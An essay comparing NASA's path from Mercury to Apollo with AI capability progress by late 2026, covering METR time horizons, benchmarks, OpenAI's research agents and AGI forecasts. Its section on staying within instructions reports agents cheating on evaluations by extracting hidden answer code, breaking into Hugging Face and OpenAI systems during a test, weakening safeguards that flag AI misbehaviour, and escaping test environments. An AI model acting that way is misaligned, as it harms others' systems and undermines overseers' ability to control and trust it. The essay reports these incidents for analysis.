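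Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking on 16 March 1966, when they joined Gemini 8 to an uncrewed target called Agena. A thruster then stuck open and spun their spacecraft at about one turn a second. Armstrong stopped the spin with the re-entry thrusters, so they had to come home early, after less than 11 hours. In September the crew of Gemini 11 found and docked with a target during their first orbit. NASA could now plan a lunar landing around rendezvous, which nobody had done a year earlier.

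### The spacewalks

Edward White made the first American spacewalk in June 1965. He spent about 20 minutes outside Gemini 4, moving with a hand-held gas gun, and enjoyed it. His success misled planners about how hard it was to work outside, because he had done little except float. When Eugene Cernan tried to work outside Gemini 9A a year later, he overheated, his visor fogged up, and he had to abandon the test of a rocket-powered backpack. Michael Collins struggled to keep hold of an Agena target vehicle on Gemini 10. Richard Gordon was so tired after attaching a tether on Gemini 11 that his spacewalk ended after about half an hour, instead of the nearly two hours planned.

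Without weight to hold him in place, an astronaut who turns a bolt also turns himself, so he has to grip something with his other hand and brace his whole body inside a stiff, pressurised suit. Aircraft flights had given astronauts some practice at working weightless, but only for about half a minute at a time, after which they could rest.

According to Pitts, the men became exhausted because they had not learned to relax their muscles, were already tired from training and preparation, and wore suits that could not remove all the heat their bodies produced. He adds that the doctors were partly guessing, because they received only a heart trace and a breathing rate from an astronaut outside the spacecraft.

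Buzz Aldrin practised underwater for Gemini 12. Trainers weighted his suit so that he neither sank nor floated, letting him rehearse a whole spacewalk at its real length. Water drags on a moving arm, but the practice showed which tasks would push him away from his work. In November 1966 he spent about five and a half hours on three spacewalks, two of them standing in an open hatch, and completed his tasks without becoming exhausted.

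The underwater training deserves much of the credit, but NASA also gave Aldrin foot restraints, waist tethers and regular rests, improved the suit's cooling and used ground tests to set a lighter workload. The pool was especially useful because it let engineers discover the need for many of these changes before the flight.

### Heat and fire

Mercury's life-support system kept every astronaut alive, but it had trouble keeping them cool. Schirra's suit overheated during his first orbit, and he brought the temperature down by gradually opening the cooling valve. Gemini's system then worked for almost fourteen days without a significant fault, which showed an endurance that a 28-hour test could not. The remaining difficulty was cooling an astronaut who was working hard outside the spacecraft. Gemini suits did this by blowing gas over his skin. Apollo astronauts wore an undergarment with water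 running through fine tubes, and the first men on the Moon were so comfortable that they almost forgot their suits.

The worst failure happened on the ground on 27 January 1967, when Grissom, White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo command module at Cape Kennedy. The hatch was closed and the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire, probably started by an electrical spark, spread through nylon netting, foam and other material that burns fiercely in oxygen. The rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut. Technicians took about five minutes to open it, and by then all three men had died.

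Hornig's second panel had warned of almost exactly this danger in April 1961. Mercury's hatch could at least be blown off, though Grissom's blew too early after his flight in July 1961, and his capsule sank. Apollo's designers chose a hatch that could not open by accident, which also removed the quickest way out.

By the end of Gemini, NASA had launched 16 crews in Mercury and Gemini, and had filled their cabins with pure oxygen on the pad without a fire. This record was weak evidence of safety because, as with the Saturn launches planned in 1960, sixteen successes in a row were still consistent with a failure rate as high as 17 per cent. NASA had run more pad tests than launches, so the real limit was lower, but the oxygen remained just as dangerous.

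After the fire, NASA filled the cabin with 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen for launch and let the pressure fall to 5 pounds per square inch during the climb. The crew then enriched the air with oxygen. Engineers replaced much of the flammable material and designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds. The first Apollo crew did not fly until more than twenty months after the fire. NASA dropped a planned series of medical experiments, so doctors learned less from the early Apollo flights than they had hoped.

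### Radiation doses on Apollo

Every Apollo astronaut carried instruments that measured radiation. These were the average skin doses in rads, from the highest to the lowest:

| Apollo flight | 14 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The Apollo 14 crew received the highest skin dose of radiation in the Apollo program, about 1/350 of NASA's 400-rad limit. Blood-forming organs received roughly 40 per cent less than the skin. The two Gemini 10 astronauts had received 0.67 and 0.77 rads during three days in an unusually high Earth orbit, more than some crews received on flights to the Moon.

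The plan to cross the Van Allen belts quickly had worked. No large solar eruption occurred during a flight, so the fear of one remained reasonable. NASA estimated that the eruptions of August 1972 would have given men inside the command module 360 rads to the skin and 35 rads to the blood-forming organs. Both doses were within Apollo's limits, so the serious danger would have been to men outside the module.

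In 1952 the scientist Cornelius Tobias suggested that heavy cosmic-ray particles might make people see flashes of light. Astronauts on Apollo 11 and later flights reported such flashes in the dark, although experiments during the programme did not prove the cause.

### Ten doublings in 55 months

The longest American spaceflight lasted 15 minutes and 22 seconds, or 0.256 hours, in May 1961. By 18 December 1965 it was 330.6 hours. The record had therefore grown by a factor of

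330.6 ÷ 0.256 ≈ 1,291,

which is about 10.3 doublings, since 2<sup>10.3</sup> is close to 1,291. Dividing the 55.4 months between the two flights by 10.3 gives one doubling every 5.4 months.

| Flight | Launch | Duration | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom 7 | 5 May 1961 | 15 min 22 s | |
| Glenn | 20 February 1962 | 4 h 55 min | 4.3 |
| Schirra | 3 October 1962 | 9 h 13 min | 0.9 |
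| Cooper | 15 May 1963 | 34 h 20 min | 1.9 |
| Gemini 4 | 3 June 1965 | 96 h 56 min | 1.5 |
| Gemini 5 | 21 August 1965 | 190 h 56 min | 1.0 |
| Gemini 7 | 4 December 1965 | 330 h 35 min | 0.8 |

The doublings were not evenly spaced. More than four of them came from replacing the Redstone with the Atlas, which could put a capsule into orbit, where it could stay for hours. The record did not change for two years after Cooper's flight, while engineers finished the Gemini spacecraft. Counting from Glenn's flight instead of Shepard's raises the average doubling time to about seven and a half months.

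Flights became about a thousand times longer between 1961 and 1965 because NASA built vehicles that could stay up longer and flew them when they were ready. Doctors also influenced how quickly flight length increased. Berry recalled that NASA had wanted an early Gemini flight of seven days, but after seeing Schirra's and Cooper's blood pressure, the doctors preferred four days, then eight, then fourteen. They stopped at fourteen because no Apollo mission was going to last longer.

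Projecting the trend forward shows how much it depended on that goal. If the length of the longest flight had kept growing at the same rate for another 43 months, until the Moon landing in July 1969, it would have doubled eight more times, to almost ten years. Apollo 11 lasted eight days. No American flew for longer than Borman and Lovell until 1973, when NASA had a space station and a reason to make longer flights.

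### Which evidence of 1961 predicted best

Calculation was the most accurate guide wherever engineers knew the relevant laws. Schirra reached Gemini 7 by flying calculated maneuvers, after McDivitt had failed to reach his own target by instinct on an earlier flight. Crews who followed calculated paths through the radiation belts received small doses. There was no comparable way to calculate how spaceflight would affect the body, and the one serious attempt to extrapolate medical trends, made before Gemini 7, was too pessimistic.

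The best predictions about the body came from tests that exposed people to some of the stresses of spaceflight. Bed rest and water immersion had pointed to faintness, weaker muscles and bone loss. Centrifuge tests had shown that a man could withstand the g forces, and X-15 flights that he could fly well with a racing pulse. These tests were right about the kind of effect more often than about its size or timing. They also worked only for the stresses they reproduced, which is why aircraft flights with half a minute of weightlessness did little to predict how exhausting a two-hour spacewalk would be.

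Animal flights correctly indicated that the heart and lungs would keep working, and Ham's flight usefully exposed faults in the equipment. The two crewed flights provided good evidence about piloting but not about motion sickness, because neither man left his seat. Titov's day in orbit, which came after Kennedy's speech, was a better guide to the motion sickness on Apollo 8 than all the American flights in between.

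Expert judgement had the most mixed record. Hornig's second panel used its strongest language to warn that astronauts might be close to collapse, but none of them collapsed. It was right about the fire risk from oxygen on the launch pad. The panel gave the medical warning because measurements were missing, which left almost any outcome possible. Its fire warning was based on well-understood chemistry and a specific procedure that engineers could have changed.

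## What AI systems have demonstrated by late 2026

One successful flight would clearly meet Kennedy's goal. Goals for AI are less definite, so how close AI systems are to meeting them depends partly on how the goals are defined.

### Three goals

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of domains. A system could meet this definition before any company deployed it.

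A second goal is AI that transforms the economy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition concerns effects, a very capable system would not meet it for years if companies adopted it slowly. A narrower system might meet it early by automating scientific research.

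The third goal is AI beyond human ability, or superintelligence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that outperformed every mathematician but could not manage a long project would not meet this definition.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The questions differed mainly in that one asked about tasks and the other about occupations, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that companies must deploy the technology as well as build it, but the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption,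 in both questions.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it work through many steps, then attempts each task six times.

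METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

P(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where P is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If *β* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

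The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

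By early 2026 the agents were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

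METR therefore added much longer tasks and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The older figures suggest a similar pace. The length rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months.

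The figure of a working week is rougher than the earlier figures of an hour or two, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. METR's times are also for someone new to the project, and a person who already knew the code might need much less than a week.

Equal steps on METR's chart do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The fast growth of the early years now looks less impressive, but this objection does not apply to the growth since 2025.

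### Near-perfect scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out something unfamiliar. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1 per cent. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent.

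How a developer connects a model to the games greatly affects its score. In November the foundation confirmed a score of 100 per cent for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup. The lower score is still an enormous advance on March, and it is a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem that nobody had adapted for it.

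FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI, a research group, launched it in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer tell the best models apart.

AI systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so their skill is not limited to the already-solved problems that a fixed test may contain. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

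By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture holds that if a map built from polynomials has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. To check the counterexample, a mathematician only has to compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

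These are the clearest demonstrations of AI ability in 2026, because the answers could not have been in any training data. They also come from a field where a proof is either right or wrong, so developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

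The best models have more room to improve on newer tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven professional fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12 per cent on it in November. The test was designed to be difficult for the strongest models, so a low score was likely at first. Initial scores on ARC-AGI-3 were even lower.

### Tasks that call for judgement

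METR's November update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. Researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated designs from Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar". But there were only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Ratings by expert staff are also less precise than automated tests of a program, and two experts may disagree about what is useful.

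In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them held the top places on its index of AI capabilities. This is strong evidence that the best models could not yet replace those employees, but weaker evidence about how much they would help an employee who checked and corrected their work.

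### Assignments inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform in daily research. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

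By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI measured running time, so eight hours spent on a failed experiment count the same as eight hours spent on a successful one, though Fortune (2026) described the figure as three days of research output.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November, again under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents, so the figures may overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

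Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The other 75 per cent includes any tasks that agents finished with a researcher's help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in presenting it as a failure rate.

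OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep them.

People outside the company are delegating longer tasks too. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure measures requests, some of which must have failed.

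### A working week or sixteen minutes

METR's tests and OpenAI's records differ widely on what the same generation of models can do. Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the real horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal reports that the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

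Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published success rates gives almost the same answer. The calculation below takes 2.8 hours as the middle of the shorter band and 5.7 hours as the middle of the longer one:

| Tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, done without help | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours, done without help | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
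| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the estimates suggest that much of the dispute is about which success rate to use. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Naam emphasises the 80% horizon, which barely moved, and concludes that progress on real work is much slower than the charts predict.

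The size of the gap is harder to dismiss, because a 40-hour working week is about 18 times the 50% horizon in the table. Part of the difference arises because METR times newcomers on its tasks, and part because the organisations count different things as a task. METR's tasks are well specified, and its staff check that they work. But a researcher's request may leave out something only a colleague would know, or rest on an idea that turns out to be wrong.

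Naam discusses the objection that some requests may be impossible. If 15 per cent of the tasks researchers assign were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to succeed on 80 per cent of all tasks. The flatter curve in October fits this explanation, since an impossible task fails whether it is short or long. But the curve would also fit agents that still make careless mistakes on short tasks, and OpenAI's success rates do not distinguish between the two explanations.

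In its guidance on the chart, METR notes that most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks with automatic scoring, and that agents did worse in its studies when people judged their work as a whole. A horizon of one working week is therefore good evidence that AI can do a week of clearly defined programming about half the time, but poor evidence that it can do an employee's job for a week.

### AI research at Anthropic

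AI's effect on AI research matters for all three goals because faster research would bring each closer. METR has tried to measure this effect with a trial and with an investigation inside Anthropic.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small pilot trial in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled, though chance could still matter in a trial this small. The trial covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it does not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

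The investigation drew on much more information but published less of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. These figures come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version.

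Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The main public measure is an index that combines scores on many tests, so it is open to the same doubt as METR's chart. Models could be improving twice as fast on tests but more slowly at work that calls for judgement.

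Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. AI capability depends on better methods and on the computing power that developers use for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate, and Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally,

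rate of discovery ∝ labour<sup>1/2</sup> × computing power for experiments<sup>1/2</sup>.

With the same computing power, researchers would need 4 times the labour to double the rate and 9 times to triple it. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a 12-fold gain from AI.

The two figures agree, but the first depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, the same speed-up would require only about 3 to 5 times the labour. People also often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

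In September METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It used five difficult tasks and asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate in the model's safety report was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A larger estimate followed six weeks later, after a deeper investigation.

### Staying within instructions

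An AI system that can do a week's work is less useful, and more dangerous, if it ignores limits on how to do it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when a model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task ruled out. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, which made it harder to tell how capable the model was.

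In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, and the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI knew about this failure and had worked to prevent it, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct. Even no violations in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent. At that rate,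 a company that ran 1,000 agents on such tasks could expect about 30 violations.

An OpenAI incident report of 20 October described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over what the state counted as at least 80 cases of agents escaping their test environments. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times agents ran without trouble. But these incidents do show that agents have broken important limits in real systems as well as in tests designed to tempt them.

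### Forecasts

Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, AGI forecasts had moved closer across several methods but still covered a wide range. Forecasts from autumn 2026 are mostly about automated AI research, which could come before AGI or help bring it about.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey, median | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
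| The same survey, median | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | 2030s |
| Some leaders of AI companies, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | Within one to four years |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028, as a goal |
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026, in Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
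| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation |

Cotra's date comes from a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, and should not be taken as a firm prediction. The extrapolation combines two claims that Davidson (2026) separates in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra labour, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

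People who work at AI companies have the best information about their products, but they also have a financial interest in how capable those products seem. That interest does not explain all of their statements. According to Fortune, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The models had reached about 40 by November, although on a different set of tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, are more than 100 times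 as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts that were too low were of test scores and the pace of research at one company. *AI 2027* was too high because it treated horizons on tests as horizons in everyday work.

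## Whether the two distances can be compared

Neil Armstrong stood on the Moon eight years and eleven weeks after Shepard's fifteen-minute flight. Having so little experience in May 1961 did not mean a long wait, and it need not mean one for AI.

NASA quickly met some requirements for which it had no experience. Nobody had docked two spacecraft when Kennedy spoke, but Armstrong and Scott did it less than five years later. Similarly, METR's staff found in November 2026 that none of the tests AI models had designed for them were useful, but this doesn't show that useful ones are decades away.

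Apollo shows that a tiny demonstration does not always mean a long wait, but a single case cannot show how often the wait is short. The United States landed people on the Moon within nine years. The Soviet Union, which started from a roughly similar position and had more flight experience in May 1961, later tried to land a cosmonaut there and never did. Apollo comes to mind first because it succeeded, which makes it a biased sample of ambitious projects.

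### A landing and a definition

AGI has no test as clear as landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions. A 1997 definition requires systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. Another requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. A system could easily meet the second definition and fail the first.

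*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks should count or how to combine the scores. The goal of a lunar landing led to clear subgoals and came with a clear metric, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues a field's goal should.

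A narrower goal avoids some of this trouble. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when overall AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. But in early November 2026 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. The threshold fell near the middle of METR's range of uncertainty, so judging whether Anthropic had met it depended on an estimate, whereas NASA could directly confirm that Apollo 11 had landed.

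Sarma and colleagues suggest simpler warning signs, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. These resemble NASA's intermediate milestones, and the first may be only one or two doublings beyond the working week that METR measured. But NASA knew how docking and long flights contributed to a landing, while it is much less clear what else AGI would require once a model could finish a month-long software project.

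### Surface area

Engineers in 1961 could list most of what a Moon landing still needed. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why such a list matters. It asks how anyone could tell that AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away, meaning that enough government spending could achieve it within a few years.

Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", their term for how easily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. More money speeds up work on a problem with a large surface area. When the surface area is small, progress may depend on a few theorists making one discovery after another, and hiring thousands more people would not help much.

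Levin and Maas's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40 per cent of national income on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into pieces such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses. They use the term "runway" for the period in which a huge engineering effort can succeed. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year at their peaks, equivalent to roughly $80 billion in the American economy of 2020.

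They considered three possibilities for AGI. Researchers might still be approaching the runway, which they thought most likely. They might already be on it without knowing, if existing methods needed only more data and computing power. Or there might be no runway, if one last discovery would suddenly make existing machines capable of AGI.

Levin and Maas proposed six signals for telling how large the surface area has become. The table applies them to both goals.

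| Signal | Moon landing, May 1961 | AGI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that add up to the goal | Nearly complete, although NASA had not chosen a route | Partial for automated AI research, poor for AGI as a whole |
| A known relation between resources and results | Rough estimates based on rocket size | Regular for some measures of performance, unknown for AGI |
| Progress that depends more on money than on discoveries | Mostly money | Heavily dependent on computing power, but also on better methods |
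| Several approaches that people can try in parallel | Three routes to the Moon | Many developers, mostly using related techniques |
| Fast feedback | Slow, since each test needed a rocket | Fast for code and proofs, slow for research directions |
| Behaviour of people with inside knowledge | NASA and the Defense Department recommended a landing | Companies set dates for automated research |

Apollo had a better list of sub-problems to solve, though the 1961 list omitted the exhaustion of spacewalking astronauts and the sickness that came with a roomier cabin. AI developers get faster feedback. They can run thousands of programming tests in a day, while learning the effects of fourteen days of weightlessness took at least fourteen days.

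The sixth signal has changed most since 2020. Levin and Maas observed then that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, that almost none claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and that neither the United States nor China seemed to fear the other would reach AGI by surprise. They took this as evidence that the runway was still ahead. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that advises the United States on securing its advantage "on an uncertain path to superintelligence". The paper recommends keeping many options open because so much about the path is unknown, which suggests that the United States does not yet have a roadmap.

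Heavy spending suggests that the spenders believe a goal is within reach, but they can be wrong. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI. The agency thought it was on the runway to AGI but was nowhere near that point.

A second change affects Levin and Maas's reasoning. They assumed that money could buy computers but not reliably buy discoveries, since doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of advances. They discussed AI that improves AI mainly as something that would follow AGI. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that a company can now buy some research labour in the form of computing power. If so, the surface area is growing before AGI arrives, at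 least for the parts of research that models do well.

Their case for expecting a runway at all is weaker. They point out that the closest precedents, including Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, all succeeded through large-scale engineering. Because the list includes only successes, it doesn't show how often such projects fail.

### Zeros and percentages

Freedom 7 did not dock with another spacecraft, land on another body or take off from one. AI has fewer capabilities that are missing entirely, and many tasks on which models succeed some of the time. Models already write software, prove theorems and carry out research tasks, so much of the remaining distance may lie in how reliably they work and in how many fields. This is the strongest objection to the comparison, because AI has no obvious equivalent to a ratio like that between the two flights' durations,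 with Apollo 11 lasting about 763 times as long as Freedom 7.

AI time horizons vary widely between kinds of task. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. It estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. These models are now old, but if the same ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for visual computer use.

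Reliability is harder to measure. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks in a row and a failure in any of them spoils the result. An agent that succeeds at each task half the time would finish the job about once in a million attempts. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing, it would need to succeed at each task

0.9<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 99.5 per cent

of the time. On METR's curve, with the steepness *β* set to 1, the 99% horizon is only 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so 40 hours shrinks to about 24 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the answer. It expects them to follow a similar trend. OpenAI's records give some reason for doubt, since the 80% horizon estimated from them barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

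Apollo also had a reliability gap, since its life support needed roughly a seventyfold cut in the risk of failure. But NASA's engineers could take apart a valve that stuck and redesign it, while a developer usually cannot trace an AI model's careless mistake to a single part.

### Apollo as a model for AI policy

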